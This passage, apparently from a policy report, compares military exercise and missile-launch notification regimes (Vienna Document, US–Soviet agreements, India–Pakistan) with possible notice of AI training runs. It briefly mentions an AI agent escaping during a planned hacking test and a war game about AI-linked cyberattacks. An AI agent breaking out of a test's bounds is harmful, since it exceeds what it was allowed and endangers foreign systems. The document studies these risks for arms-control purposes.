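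No war followed, and later Western estimates came much closer to the official number. A Swedish officer who observed the exercise reported about 12,400 troops. Some of the earlier difference came from how people defined the exercise. Russian state media had described large Northern Fleet drills in August as a preparatory phase of Zapad, and including such activities would give a far higher total than counting only the soldiers under the Zapad command.

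Belarus told all OSCE members about the Zapad 2017 exercise in July and invited observers, so it was reasonably open by the standards of the Vienna Document. It still caused alarm, because Russia had used earlier exercises to prepare for military action. The declared troop count was also so close to the threshold for mandatory observation that it looked like a trick, even if it was roughly true.

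Russia itself put the total for Zapad 2021 at about 200,000 troops, while Belarus counted about 12,800 on its own territory. The first figure was useful for impressing NATO and the second for staying below the 13,000 threshold. Many Western analysts thought the larger figure was inflated. A government that wants to look both strong and harmless can publish two numbers for one activity, and a developer might similarly give one figure to its investors and another to a foreign ministry.

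#### Why nobody closed the gaps

Russia and the NATO members have both wanted to update the Vienna Document, but never at the same time. The 2011 edition ended an 11-year deadlock, according to the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia proposed several further changes before 2014, but the United States and its allies showed little interest, mainly because Russia had suspended a separate treaty that limited tanks and other heavy weapons. Later the NATO members became interested, but Russia withdrew its proposals and demanded that NATO first give up its policy of containing Russia. In December 2020, 43 OSCE members called for an update. Proposals included lower thresholds, more inspections and independent fact-finding missions, but every member must agree to any change.

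### Ukraine from 2014 to the invasion

When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine invited other OSCE members to send unarmed military and civilian personnel to dispel concerns about military activity. They began in Odesa, in southern Ukraine, but could not get into Crimea. By that October, 27 states had taken part in 19 visits to Ukraine to check compliance, and 11 had taken part in five visits to Russia. The visitors could not enter the parts of Ukraine outside government control, where their findings would have mattered most.

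In the spring of 2021 Russia gathered troops near the Ukrainian border and in Crimea. Ukraine asked for an explanation and, when it got none, called a meeting. Russia said that it had no obligation to answer and reportedly stayed away. In May it did accept a Swiss inspection in the border regions of Voronezh and Belgorod, but by then some of the troops had withdrawn. Davis notes in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe* that the inspection report remains restricted to OSCE members. Russia did not attack that year.

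In November 2021, thousands of Russian troops returned to the border. Around the same time, Russian officers travelled to Latvia to inspect Latvian forces. Latvia had planned its own inspection in the Russian regions of Bryansk and Smolensk for 24–29 January 2022. Russia refused it because of the Covid-19 pandemic and then stopped hosting all such visits. Latvia's defence ministry replied that the pandemic had not stopped Russia from moving large numbers of troops.

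Russia and Belarus had meanwhile agreed to hold a joint exercise, Allied Resolve, in Belarus from 10 to 20 February. On 9 February Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus for details, including the numbers of troops, tanks and aircraft flights. Belarus replied that the exercise was too small to require notice, an answer Estonian officials called "insufficient". The Russian ambassador in Minsk also said that the exercise was too small and that there was nothing to worry about, although NATO had estimated a week earlier that about 30,000 Russian troops would soon be in Belarus.

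On 11 February Ukraine asked Russia to explain its activities near the border and in Crimea. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed. The OSCE members met on 15 and 18 February, and Russia attended neither meeting. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said President Putin had also assured him that Russia would not make the crisis worse. Only Ukraine's request to Belarus seemed to get a friendly response. On 14 February Belarus agreed that the two countries' defence ministers would visit each other's exercises, which Ukraine's minister called a positive signal.

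By then Russia had about 190,000 troops around Ukraine. On 20 February, when Allied Resolve was supposed to end, Belarus announced that the exercise would continue. Four days later Russia attacked from the north, east and south, sending some of its forces from Belarus. As in Czechoslovakia in 1968, the exercise had brought troops into position, and one of the last visible warnings was that they did not leave on time.

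### What remains of the system

Russia went further in 2023 and withheld the yearly data on its armed forces. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment*, quotes Russia's explanation that the Czech Republic had stopped applying the document to Russia and that Ukraine had refused to take part in the exchange. Russia argued that any data it supplied would reach both countries. It also accused 29 states of sending notices late, and complained that it had learned about Orion-23, a large multinational exercise in France, from the press. The US State Department answered that the United States was still sending all the required information to every member, including Russia.

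Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had already said in August 2022 that without trust the checks became "a source of intelligence information". Daley expects the same conflict between checking and secrecy in an agreement on AI, and in Europe it arose in a system that had worked for three decades. A country at war has good reason to hide where its units are, so a system that depends on sharing that data is unlikely to survive a war between its members.

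The other members did not follow Russia out of the exchange. By February 2023, 50 of the 57 members had supplied their data, four were late, and two had not taken part for years. Russia left open the possibility of returning, saying that it was not renouncing the document and that its future conduct would depend on others. Its ally Belarus takes part in the exchange and could pass on the data it receives to Russia.

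Formal notice and invitations still went out for the Zapad 2025 exercise, but most of the neighbours relied on their own defences. Belarus announced about 13,000 participants, the level that makes observers compulsory, and said it had moved the main activities away from its western border. It invited all the other members to observe, and three NATO states sent officers: the United States, Turkey and Hungary. Russian drones entered Polish airspace on 10 September. Two days later, on the day the final phase began, Poland closed its border with Belarus. Poland also held its own exercise with more than 30,000 troops.

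No later edition has replaced the 2011 text, which remains formally in force. Russia does not take part in the data exchange, so the exchange lacks information on the army that most European governments want to know about.

### A failure or a warning?

In 1986 the Stockholm rules seemed likely to achieve more than this. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, judged that no state could now mass its forces without facing prompt questions and a compulsory inspection. Russia refused an inspection and then, in February 2022, left the questions unanswered. If the rules were expected to stop an invasion, they failed.

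Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is an unfair test of the rules, because they were meant to prevent a war by misunderstanding, and there is little sign that Russia misunderstood the troops on Ukraine's side of the border. Davis argues that when a state wants war, arms control can at best give early warning, and that the Vienna Document did so in 2022 by drawing attention to the build-up. Rosa-Hernández adds that the document made it easier for Ukraine and the NATO countries to challenge Russia in public. If a question goes unanswered, a government can point this out to its voters and allies without revealing what its spies and satellites have found.

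It is less clear how much other states could learn from the silence itself. In April 2021, ten months before the invasion, Russia had also refused to explain what its troops were doing. A refusal from a state that rarely answers is only weak evidence that it plans to attack. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 25%, and Russia would ignore a question 90% of the time if it planned to attack and 75% of the time if it didn't. Its silence would then raise their estimate only to 29%.

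Russia's refusal of the Latvian inspection was better evidence. Russia had let Swiss inspectors in eight months earlier, during the same pandemic, and had just sent its own inspectors to Latvia. This made the pandemic a less plausible excuse, though many states had stopped hosting inspectors because of it. If a Russia planning an attack would refuse such a visit 80% of the time and a Russia with nothing to hide 20% of the time, the refusal would raise the same 25% probability of a planned attack to 57%. These percentages are only illustrative, but a state's break with its own recent habit is more informative than silence from a state that is usually silent.

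For AI, this record supports starting with small, frequent exchanges rather than an emergency procedure first used in a crisis. If governments had routinely answered questions about ordinary training runs for years, a failure to answer would suggest that something was wrong. The government that asked would still have to decide whether to act on that warning. In February 2022, several European governments still doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine, despite many public warnings.

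The rules had mixed results at Zapad 2017, the most useful example of the danger they were designed to reduce. Notice and invitations did not stop politicians from predicting a war. Observers provided an independent count of the troops, but it helped only after most of the alarm had passed.

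## The record of agreements on notice of missile launches and strategic exercises

A missile test is over in about half an hour, and a rival's warning satellites and radars usually detect it within minutes. The officers on duty have very little time to decide whether they are seeing a test or the start of a war. If they have advance notice of the day, the launch base and the area of ocean where the missile will come down, they can compare its track with the notice. TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) quotes Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, who explains that warning crews who expect a launch can track it and are less likely to mistake it for a nuclear attack.

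Notice of a missile test is also hard to use as cover for an attack. An army on exercise can invade with the troops it announced, as the Soviet army did in 1968. But a surprise nuclear attack would need many missiles at once, and notice of one test would not account for them.

The agreements concern ballistic missiles, which use a rocket engine to climb into a high arc and then mostly coast to their targets. Most of the terms below come from *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of launch notices.

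| Agreement | What states announce | How early | Through which office | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1971 | Missile launches that leave national territory in the other's direction | No fixed period | Hotline or diplomats | Formally in force |
| US–Soviet, 1988 | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | 24 hours | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Working |
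| US–Soviet, 1989 | One major strategic exercise a year that includes heavy bombers | 14 days | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | In force |
| India–Pakistan, 1991 | Large exercises and some troop movements | 15 to 90 days | Diplomats | Not formally ended |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets | No fixed period | Contact office in Vienna | Working, with gaps |
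| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | 72 hours | Foreign ministries and embassies | Not formally ended |

Since 2009, China and Russia have had their own agreement to notify each other of missile and space launches. They extended it in December 2020 for ten years, so it should still apply. They do not share the notices with anyone else.

### Washington and Moscow

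The 1971 agreement did not require notice of missile tests that stayed within the launching country's territory or flew in a direction other than toward the other country. President Reagan proposed in 1982 that both sides announce all long-range launches, but the Soviet Union did not want to separate such measures from a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. According to the White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), Soviet negotiators accepted the idea on a Sunday in May 1988 and handed over a draft very similar to the American one. The foreign ministers signed the agreement that Tuesday.

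The agreement has six short articles. The sender gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile or its warheads will come down. For a launch from a submarine, a general area of ocean is enough, so the notice does not reveal the submarine's exact position. Each notice is valid for four days, which lets the sender postpone a test without sending another. The messages go through two permanent offices that opened in 1988, one in the US State Department and one in the Russian defence ministry. These offices also handle notices under many other agreements.

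The 1989 agreement on strategic exercises requires each side to announce only one exercise a year. It has no end date, and either side may leave with 12 months' notice (*Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, 1990).

Both agreements have outlasted the treaties that limited the weapons. The last of those treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, as The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree on Need for New Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2026) reported. In August, Russia's foreign ministry confirmed that it still notified the United States of launches on a reciprocal basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since 1988, but the notices are confidential, so outsiders have to infer compliance from the absence of complaints.

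In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia withheld the yearly data on its army that the Vienna Document requires and stopped carrying out New START, but said it was still announcing its missile launches. It gave up the exchanges that would have helped its enemies and kept the one that protected it from a mistaken nuclear response. A launch notice also reveals little, since American satellites would see the launch anyway.

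In November 2024, Russia even notified the United States of an attack, shortly before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice did not protect the city, but American officers learned from it that the missile was not heading for a NATO country.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

A notice is useless if it does not reach the people watching the radar. The best-known example involves a scientific rocket from Norway:

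1. In December 1994 Norway informed Russia and other countries that scientists would launch a rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The launch depended on the weather, so the notice gave a window of several weeks.
2. The notice reached the Russian government, but nobody passed it on to the radar crews.
3. On the morning of 25 January 1995 the rocket took off. It had four stages, was larger than earlier research rockets from Andøya, and climbed to about 1,450 kilometres.
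4. A radar crew near Murmansk saw it rise from a region where American missile submarines might operate. It looked like a missile from one of them. A single warhead exploding at high altitude could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack.
5. The crew raised the alarm, and the warning went up through the military command to President Boris Yeltsin, whose "nuclear briefcase" connected him to his commanders.
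6. Within minutes, officers following the track worked out that the rocket would not hit Russia, and the alert ended. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen, as planned.

Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, later described the episode as one of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age. Pry thought Yeltsin, with only minutes to decide, had come close to ordering a strike because a letter had been lost.

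Others, including Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, think the danger has been exaggerated. Relations with Washington were fairly good, and a nuclear attack was unlikely to begin with a single rocket. Yeltsin also had a reason to dramatize the story, because his war in Chechnya was going badly and he wanted to look in control. The warning system arguably worked, since officers reported an unknown object, tracked it and cancelled the alarm.

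The second view seems more likely for January 1995, but that depends partly on the politics of the time. In a crisis, the same few minutes of uncertainty could have been much more dangerous. Neither side denies that a correct notice, sent weeks ahead, did not reach the people who needed it.

A notice of a training run would go through more handovers than the Norwegian letter did. It might go from a company to a regulator, then to the foreign ministry of the company's country, the rival's foreign ministry, an intelligence agency and the analysts who watch data centres. If each of the five handovers works 95% of the time, the notice reaches the analysts only 77% of the time (0.95^5). At 99%, it reaches them 95% of the time. A direct line between two permanent offices removes some of the handovers, and regular test messages can show whether the rest work.

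The Norwegian alarm strengthened interest in a closer arrangement. In 2000 the American and Russian governments agreed on a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their warning systems. A second agreement that year would have extended notice to shorter-range missiles and space launches. Neither came into operation. The governments argued about funding, taxes and liability, and Russia would not go ahead while the United States pursued missile defence in Europe. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last and that broad, intrusive ones tend to fail.

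### The Hague Code and China's notices

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation extends the practice to 145 states. A notice gives the general class of missile or space rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The Code is voluntary, and the large powers were slow to follow it. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States sent none. The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* reported that the United States decided in 2010 to start, partly to persuade Russia to resume.

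China has never joined. Alberque and colleagues suggest it fears that American intelligence would learn from the notices when to watch, and that the notices would draw attention to how often it tests. In 2021 China tested more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined. It does publish warnings to pilots and sailors, which mark an area as dangerous without giving a reason. A 2014 memorandum with the United States on notice of major military activities does not require either country to announce any particular activity.

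In September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. It told several governments beforehand, reportedly including the United States, Australia, France and New Zealand. China gave this notice voluntarily and only for this launch, and other Pacific governments complained that they had received none.

China gave notice again in July 2026, before a submarine fired a missile into the Pacific. New Zealand's foreign minister complained that the test took place "within hours of informing us", according to Reuters' *China Test Fires Missile Into Pacific, Alarming Regional Powers* (2026). Australia also received notice but called the launch destabilising, citing China's rapid military build-up and lack of openness about its intentions. *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean*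 (ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026) reports that the US State Department asked for a regular arrangement covering all such launches.

A month later, 41 states called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range launches. China's disarmament ambassador replied that his country's goodwill in announcing launches "should not be hijacked by geopolitical calculations" (Gokce, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*, 2026). In November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration sets no dates and creates no mechanism (Rotativo, *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia*, 2026).

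None of the Pacific governments that reacted appears to have taken either launch for an attack, so the notices may have worked. The governments complained about what China's missiles could do in future, a separate fear that longer notice would not have removed.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan wrote their 1991 agreement with Brasstacks in mind. The notice period grows with the size of the exercise: 15 days for large air and naval exercises, 30 for an army division, 60 for a corps (two or more divisions), and 90 for anything larger. The notifying country gives the exercise's type, area and length and the units taking part. The main force must not exercise toward the other country when close to the border.

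The agreement also covers troops sent to the border region for internal security, such as those India rushed to Punjab in January 1987. A government should announce large movements of this kind two days ahead where possible, and may use the army hotline if a movement is urgent. This is sensible because a country in a crisis can't wait 60 days to move troops.

The 2005 agreement on missile tests requires notice at least three days before a five-day launch window. It also keeps test sites at least 40 kilometres from the border and impact points at least 75 kilometres away, so a test is less likely to look like an attack even if the notice does not arrive. But it excludes cruise missiles, which fly under power like small aircraft, and most submarine-launched missiles. It also allows several launches in one window, so a notice protects less against surprise than it would if it covered a single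 test.

Indian and Pakistani officials have complained to Alberque and colleagues about missing notices. In April 2025, after an attack on tourists in Kashmir, Pakistan claimed the right to suspend all its agreements with India, and the two countries fought briefly in May. Neither has announced an end to the agreements on exercises and missile tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell how faithfully they now follow them.

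On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead, flew more than 100 kilometres into the country and crashed without killing anyone. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan, and it did not publicly acknowledge the launch until two days later. It blamed a technical fault during maintenance and later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. Some Pakistani leaders still think the launch was a deliberate test of their defences.

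No rule on advance notice could have helped, even one that covered cruise missiles, because nobody had planned the launch, but a call within minutes might have helped a great deal. The missile could carry a conventional warhead, Pakistan's radar operators had to guess where it was going, and the silence afterwards gave suspicious officials a reason to doubt the innocent explanation.

### Reporting an accident

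The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers events like the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told its neighbours nothing, and on 28 April workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive dust that had not come from their own reactors. The government admitted the accident that evening. States adopted the convention five months later, and it remains in force.

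A government must immediately report any nuclear accident that releases radioactive material and may cause harm across a border. It must tell the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, what happened, when and where, and send more information as it becomes available. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

A government can send launch notices and accident reports through the same office, but it sends them under different conditions. A government that announces a test has weeks to prepare the message and expects to look responsible. After an accident, it has incomplete facts, little time and a reason to hide its own failure. India in 2022 and the Soviet Union in 1986 both took about two days to acknowledge their accidents. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 is, like the convention, for reporting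 incidents after they happen, so a good record of using it would be weak evidence that either country would announce a planned training run.

### Why a training run is closer to an exercise

| | Missile launch | Troop exercise | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Minutes | Days or weeks | Weeks or months |
| Time for a worried rival to react | Minutes | Hours to weeks | Usually weeks or more |
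| Evidence that the notice was true | The missile lands in the announced area | The troops go home on time | Little, unless the developer reveals the model |
| What the sender has afterwards | Test data | Better-trained troops | A new AI model |

Launch notices work well under conditions that training runs mostly lack. Sensors detect a launch whether or not the launching state announces it, so a missing notice is obvious, and within the hour everyone can see whether the missile landed where it should. A training run has no such visible start or end. Like a strategic exercise, it lasts a long time, and outsiders have to guess its purpose.

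Advance notice is also less valuable for a training run than for a missile launch, because a rival has time to ask questions about the run. Much of the 1988 agreement's usefulness comes from how little time a launch leaves for questions.

A training run is harder to justify to a rival than a launch or an exercise because the model remains after the run ends. A test missile can't hurt anyone once it has fallen into the sea, but the finished model may be exactly what the rival feared. Giving notice would do as little to ease that fear as China's notices did in the Pacific.

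Some features of the launch agreements would still suit training runs. The negotiators of 1988 dealt with notice separately from arms limits, which were much harder to agree on. They kept the form short and applied it to every long-range launch, so that sending a notice did not mark any launch as suspicious. They also allowed a vague location for submarines, since this was the most sensitive detail. A notice of a training run could name a region instead of a building.

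The AI activity most like a missile launch is probably a planned test in which AI agents try to break into computer systems. Such a test can be short, and if an agent escapes, its victims may detect the intrusion within hours. A developer could announce the dates beforehand and name an office that answers the phone at any hour. Foreign defenders who traced an intrusion to that developer would then know whom to call. They would still have to stop the intrusion before calling, because an attacker could disguise its own intrusion as part of an announced test.

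## Statistical studies, experiments and war games

Measuring the effect of advance notice would require comparing similar activities with and without it. No known study has done this for training runs or military exercises. The closest statistical work is on whether joint exercises, in which the forces of two or more countries train together, provoke the country that feels threatened by them.

### North Korea and joint exercises

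The United States and South Korea have held regular joint exercises since 1976, and North Korea routinely calls them rehearsals for war. D'Orazio (2012), in *War Games*, tested whether it also behaves more aggressively around them. He used software that extracted who did what to whom from 6.5 million news documents. For each week from 1998 to 2010 he counted North Korea's hostile words, such as threats and protests, and its hostile actions, from shows of force to actual fighting. He then compared weeks near an exercise with all other weeks, allowing for a trend over time. His coefficients convert into these differences:

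| | Actions toward US | Words toward US | Actions toward South Korea | Words toward South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | +27% | −1% | +71% | +6% |
| During | +59% | +22% | +26% | −1% |
| Two weeks after | +47% | −13% | −10% | −5% |

Only the 71% and 59% increases are statistically significant at D'Orazio's 10% threshold, and about one of the twelve comparisons would pass that threshold by chance even if the exercises had no effect. He concludes that North Korea reacts to the exercises but reacts just as angrily to many other events, so the weeks around an exercise look much like any others.

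His figures are more consistent with an effect than this conclusion suggests. If exercises made no difference, an increase as large as the 71% would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Both significant increases also come from the more visible exercises, mainly the yearly field exercise with real troops. Hostile actions toward South Korea roughly doubled in the two weeks before these exercises, and hostile actions toward the United States roughly doubled during them. Other estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 26% increase in actions toward South Korea during an exercise runs from a 12% decrease to an 80% increase, so a large effect remains possible.

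The United States and South Korea always give North Korea advance notice of their exercises. D'Orazio thinks this helps explain why North Korea's reaction is so routine, because its leaders know the exercise is only an exercise and have time to prepare a response. That is plausible, but his data can't test it because they include no exercises held without notice. The largest increase came before the exercises began, when North Korea already knew about them. North Korea may have been reacting to the notice, to arriving troops or to something else that happens at that time of year.

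*How Provocative Are U.S.-ROK Exercises?*, published by Beyond Parallel, a project of the Washington think tank CSIS, covers the spring exercises of 2005 to 2016. The researchers classed relations as positive or negative before and after each exercise, and found that they generally stayed the same. But with only two categories, the study couldn't detect bad relations getting worse. The researchers also found that small provocations during and after the exercises became more common from 2009, when the exercises began to last several weeks. Part of that increase may only reflect the longer exercise period, which would contain more provocations even at the same rate.

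In *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula*, Bernhardt and Sukin (2021) reach the opposite conclusion to D'Orazio. They argue that the exercises do not deter North Korea and instead provoke hostile rhetoric and actions, which they take as a sign that it sees a serious threat to its security. D'Orazio's results for field exercises point in the same direction, so large exercises probably cause some extra hostility, though well short of war. If North Korea is afraid, decades of notice have not removed the fear. It may worry less about whether a particular exercise is an attack than about what the participating forces could do later, as the Pacific governments did after China's missile tests.

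### Exercises around the world

On average, about 41 joint exercises start each year. In *Deterrence and Restraint*, Kuo and Blankenship (2022) studied the effect of these exercises on conflict between 1973 and 2003. They looked at pairs of states and counted each state's behaviour toward the other as a separate observation, such as the United States' behaviour toward Russia and Russia's toward the United States. Since states may hold more exercises where they already expect trouble, a simple comparison could make exercises appear to cause conflicts that would have happened anyway. Kuo and Blankenship therefore first modelled what leads one state to start a conflict with another, and then estimated whether exercises made the conflict escalate.

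One study found that joint military exercises in general did not escalate conflict, and that exercises between allies made escalation less likely. Its explanation is that an alliance both deters the rival and restrains the partners, while a partner without an alliance may feel emboldened by the exercise. Georgia took part in a 16-country exercise in 2008, and a month later its president acted against a breakaway province, believing that he had Western support. Russia intervened and war followed. NATO's yearly Reforger exercises, by contrast, never led to fighting with the Warsaw Pact.

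In *Will NATO Military Exercises Deter Russian Expansion?* (Blankenship, 2022), published three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, one of the two researchers applied the results to that crisis. He expected exercises among NATO members to help protect the Baltic states, but thought exercises with Ukraine would do little to deter Russia. He argued that exercises between states that are not allies are so common that a rival can't tell what they mean, while an alliance makes the meaning clearer.

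These results do not contradict those of Bernhardt and Sukin, because an exercise can provoke threats and small incidents without starting a war. A worldwide average can also hide the effect of the most alarming exercises. Bernhardt's dissertation, *The causes and consequences of joint military exercises*, describes how armed forces turned to exercises after the Cold War to prepare for peacekeeping and natural disasters. Few governments would find such exercises threatening. The two-stage method also corrects only for causes of conflict that the researchers can measure, which exclude private intelligence about a rival's plans.

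### Do notice agreements reduce disputes?

No known statistical study isolates the effect of notice agreements on disputes. Such a study would face a selection problem, because states tend to sign these agreements when their relations are already improving. The Stockholm rules of 1986, for example, became possible only after the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to inspections.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals, and relations are improving in half of them. Each year 10% of the improving pairs have a dispute, compared with 30% of the others. Most improving pairs sign a notice agreement, few of the others do, and the agreement has no effect at all. The result is:

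| Relations | Pairs that sign | Their disputes | Pairs that do not sign | Their disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Not improving | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| All | 50 | 7 (14%) | 50 | 13 (26%) |

The pairs that signed the agreement have about half as many disputes, although it had no effect. A researcher who compared only pairs with similar relations would correctly find no difference. But nobody can measure precisely whether relations are improving, and the agreement itself may be one of the signs that they are.

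Agreements signed after a crisis can also look more effective than they are. India and Pakistan signed their notification agreement after the Brasstacks crisis, and most years are calmer than a year in which two countries nearly go to war. Tension is therefore likely to fall after such an agreement even if nobody ever sends a notice.

Governments choose the size of their exercises, and some may choose it to avoid having to give notice, as the figure announced for Zapad 2017 led many to suspect. This makes it less reliable to compare exercises just above the size that requires notice with those just below it, which should otherwise be almost equally alarming.

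A better comparison would use the Stockholm agreement, which lowered the threshold for notice from 25,000 troops to 13,000. A researcher could compare how neighbours reacted to exercises between those two sizes before and after the change. Exercises above 25,000 troops, which required notice throughout, would show how much reactions were changing anyway as the Cold War ended. The estimate would be rough, because few exercises fell between the two thresholds, but it would come closer to the effect of notice than a comparison of states that signed with states that didn't.

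### How people react to messages and costly signals

In a laboratory, researchers can control who sends a message and what it costs. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, had people play a game in which a defender faces a series of challengers:

1. The defender is secretly either strong, so that fighting pays, or weak, so that giving way pays.
2. Each challenger sees how the defender treated earlier ones, and decides whether to challenge or stay out.
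3. If challenged, the defender fights or gives way.

In one version the players could not communicate. In the other, the defender first sent each challenger a message saying whether it would fight. No other player saw the message, and the defender met each challenger only once, so an empty threat carried no penalty. In theory, every defender should therefore threaten to fight, and challengers should ignore the threat.

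Nearly all defenders sent threats, but challengers in the early rounds were still more likely to back down after receiving one. Defenders who had made a threat also became more willing to fight. Tingley and Walter suggest that the threats may have had an effect because the players were inexperienced. If so, notices might influence governments most in the first years of an agreement, before officials have learned how much to trust them.

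Tingley and Walter warn that political leaders may communicate differently from students, who are the usual subjects of such experiments. Their game also tests threats, whereas a notice is meant to reassure. A threat only has to make the challenger think that fighting is possible, but a reassuring message has to make the receiver think that an attack is unlikely. The success of purely verbal threats in the game therefore does not show that purely verbal reassurance would work.

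In other experiments that Tingley and Walter review, talk helps when the players already have an interest in cooperating but usually does little when their interests conflict. In *The Value of Cheap-Talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions* (Sundali and Seale), 80 people in groups of 20 could announce whether they planned to enter a market with limited room. They exaggerated their intention to enter, and the announcements did not change how the others played.

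In a bargaining experiment by Croson and colleagues, liars did better at first, but the other players punished them later. This supports Fearon's exception for states that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation.

Statistical work on real disputes also suggests that words alone are not enough. According to Tingley and Walter, Anne Sartori found in a 2005 study of militarised disputes from 1816 to 1993 that diplomacy could change an adversary's mind about fighting, but only when the sender had already made its words credible through the costly use of force.

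People in experiments tend to be more honest than the theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon (2018), in *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game*, suggest that senders reveal so much because they fail to think through what would happen if they sent a different message. Governments employ staff to think this through, so this kind of honesty may be rarer in an official notice.

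The evidence for costly signals is better, and some of it comes from politicians. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The experiment tested public threats, which "tie hands", and costly preparations such as mobilisation, which "sink costs". Both affected how determined the legislators and the Israeli public thought a foreign state was.

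Yarhi-Milo and colleagues note that there had been little direct evidence of how leaders understand costly signals, so this evidence is useful support for the theory. But the legislators were judging a foreign state's resolve, and nobody asked them whether a costly gesture, such as delaying an activity or admitting inspectors, would convince them that a state was harmless.

### War games about advanced AI

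War games let people make decisions in situations without precedent. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies developing advanced AI. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and other people involved in the game described the patterns that facilitators had seen in 43 sessions over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising, and cybersecurity played a critical part in them. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold. The sessions suggest that players see the value of cooperation but still find it hard to rely on a rival's promise.

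RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise closer to an AI accident. In its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, published in 2025, players acted as senior US officials responding to a wave of cyberattacks linked to AI while unsure who or what was behind them. The scenario begins after something has gone wrong, so it is more relevant to incident reports than to advance notice.

Neither game compared sessions with and without notice of training runs, and no other published game is known to have done so. War games are also better at suggesting what might happen than at measuring how often it would. Facilitators choose the scenario and the players influence one another, so each session yields only one outcome. If half of the 43 sessions had included a duty to give notice, and half of the rest had ended in an attack, the duty would have had to cut the share of sessions ending in an attack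 by nearly 40 percentage points for the designers to detect its effect reliably.

### An experiment that would test notice

No published experiment on notice of training runs is known. The worked example in the theory section could supply the probabilities for one:

1. A computer secretly makes each sender harmless or hostile.
2. The receiver sees large computing activity from most hostile senders and some harmless ones.
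3. In the first version of the game, senders can't communicate. In the second they can send a notice that nobody can check. In the third they can send one only if they accept a delay, which gives the receiver time to prepare.
4. The receiver estimates the chance that the sender is hostile, and then decides whether to wait, speed up its own programme by cutting safety, or sabotage the run.

Players would earn real money based on the results, and some harmless senders would miss their chance to give notice, as careless developers might. In the first version, the right estimate after large activity is again 25%. In the other two, it depends on how often hostile senders give notice, which the experiment would also measure. The researchers would count how often receivers attack harmless senders and how often they leave hostile ones alone. They would include cases in which no notice arrived, because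 leaving those out would hide the damage done by missing notices.

Half of the rounds should give a large reward for moving first. Baliga and Sjöström's theory predicts that non-binding messages will fail in those rounds, but a delay might still work.

The experiment would need to be fairly large. If receivers sabotage 30% of harmless runs when they get no notice, detecting a fall to 20% would take about 290 harmless runs in each version, by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). Only three-quarters of the runs that look large are harmless, so each version would need about 390 large-looking runs, for a total of about 1,160 across the three versions. Testing both sizes of reward separately would double that to about 2,300. The number would be higher if the same people played many rounds, because each person's decisions tend to be similar.

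Students could play first, then officials and intelligence analysts. A survey like the one in the Knesset would take officials less time. Each official would read about a foreign training run, with or without a notice, and say how they would respond. But such samples are small. Even if all 120 members of the Knesset took part, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more.

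## What a rival can observe of a training run from outside

A rival can usually find a large data centre well before it opens and estimate how much power its computers could use. It is much harder to tell from outside whether those computers are training a model, so a government may not know when a training run has gone ahead without notice.

| Sign | What it reveals | How early | How precisely |
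|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Location, size and progress of a site | One to three and a half years before the site opens | Dates to within weeks or months |
| Cooling equipment | Power the computers could use | Late in construction | Usually within a factor of 1.4 |
| Power supply and permits | Present and planned capacity | Sometimes before building starts | Fairly good, but plans change |
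| Chip purchases | A company's total stock of chips | About three months before the chips are in use | By company, not by site |
| Hiring | Growth of a developer's staff | Unknown | No known measurement |
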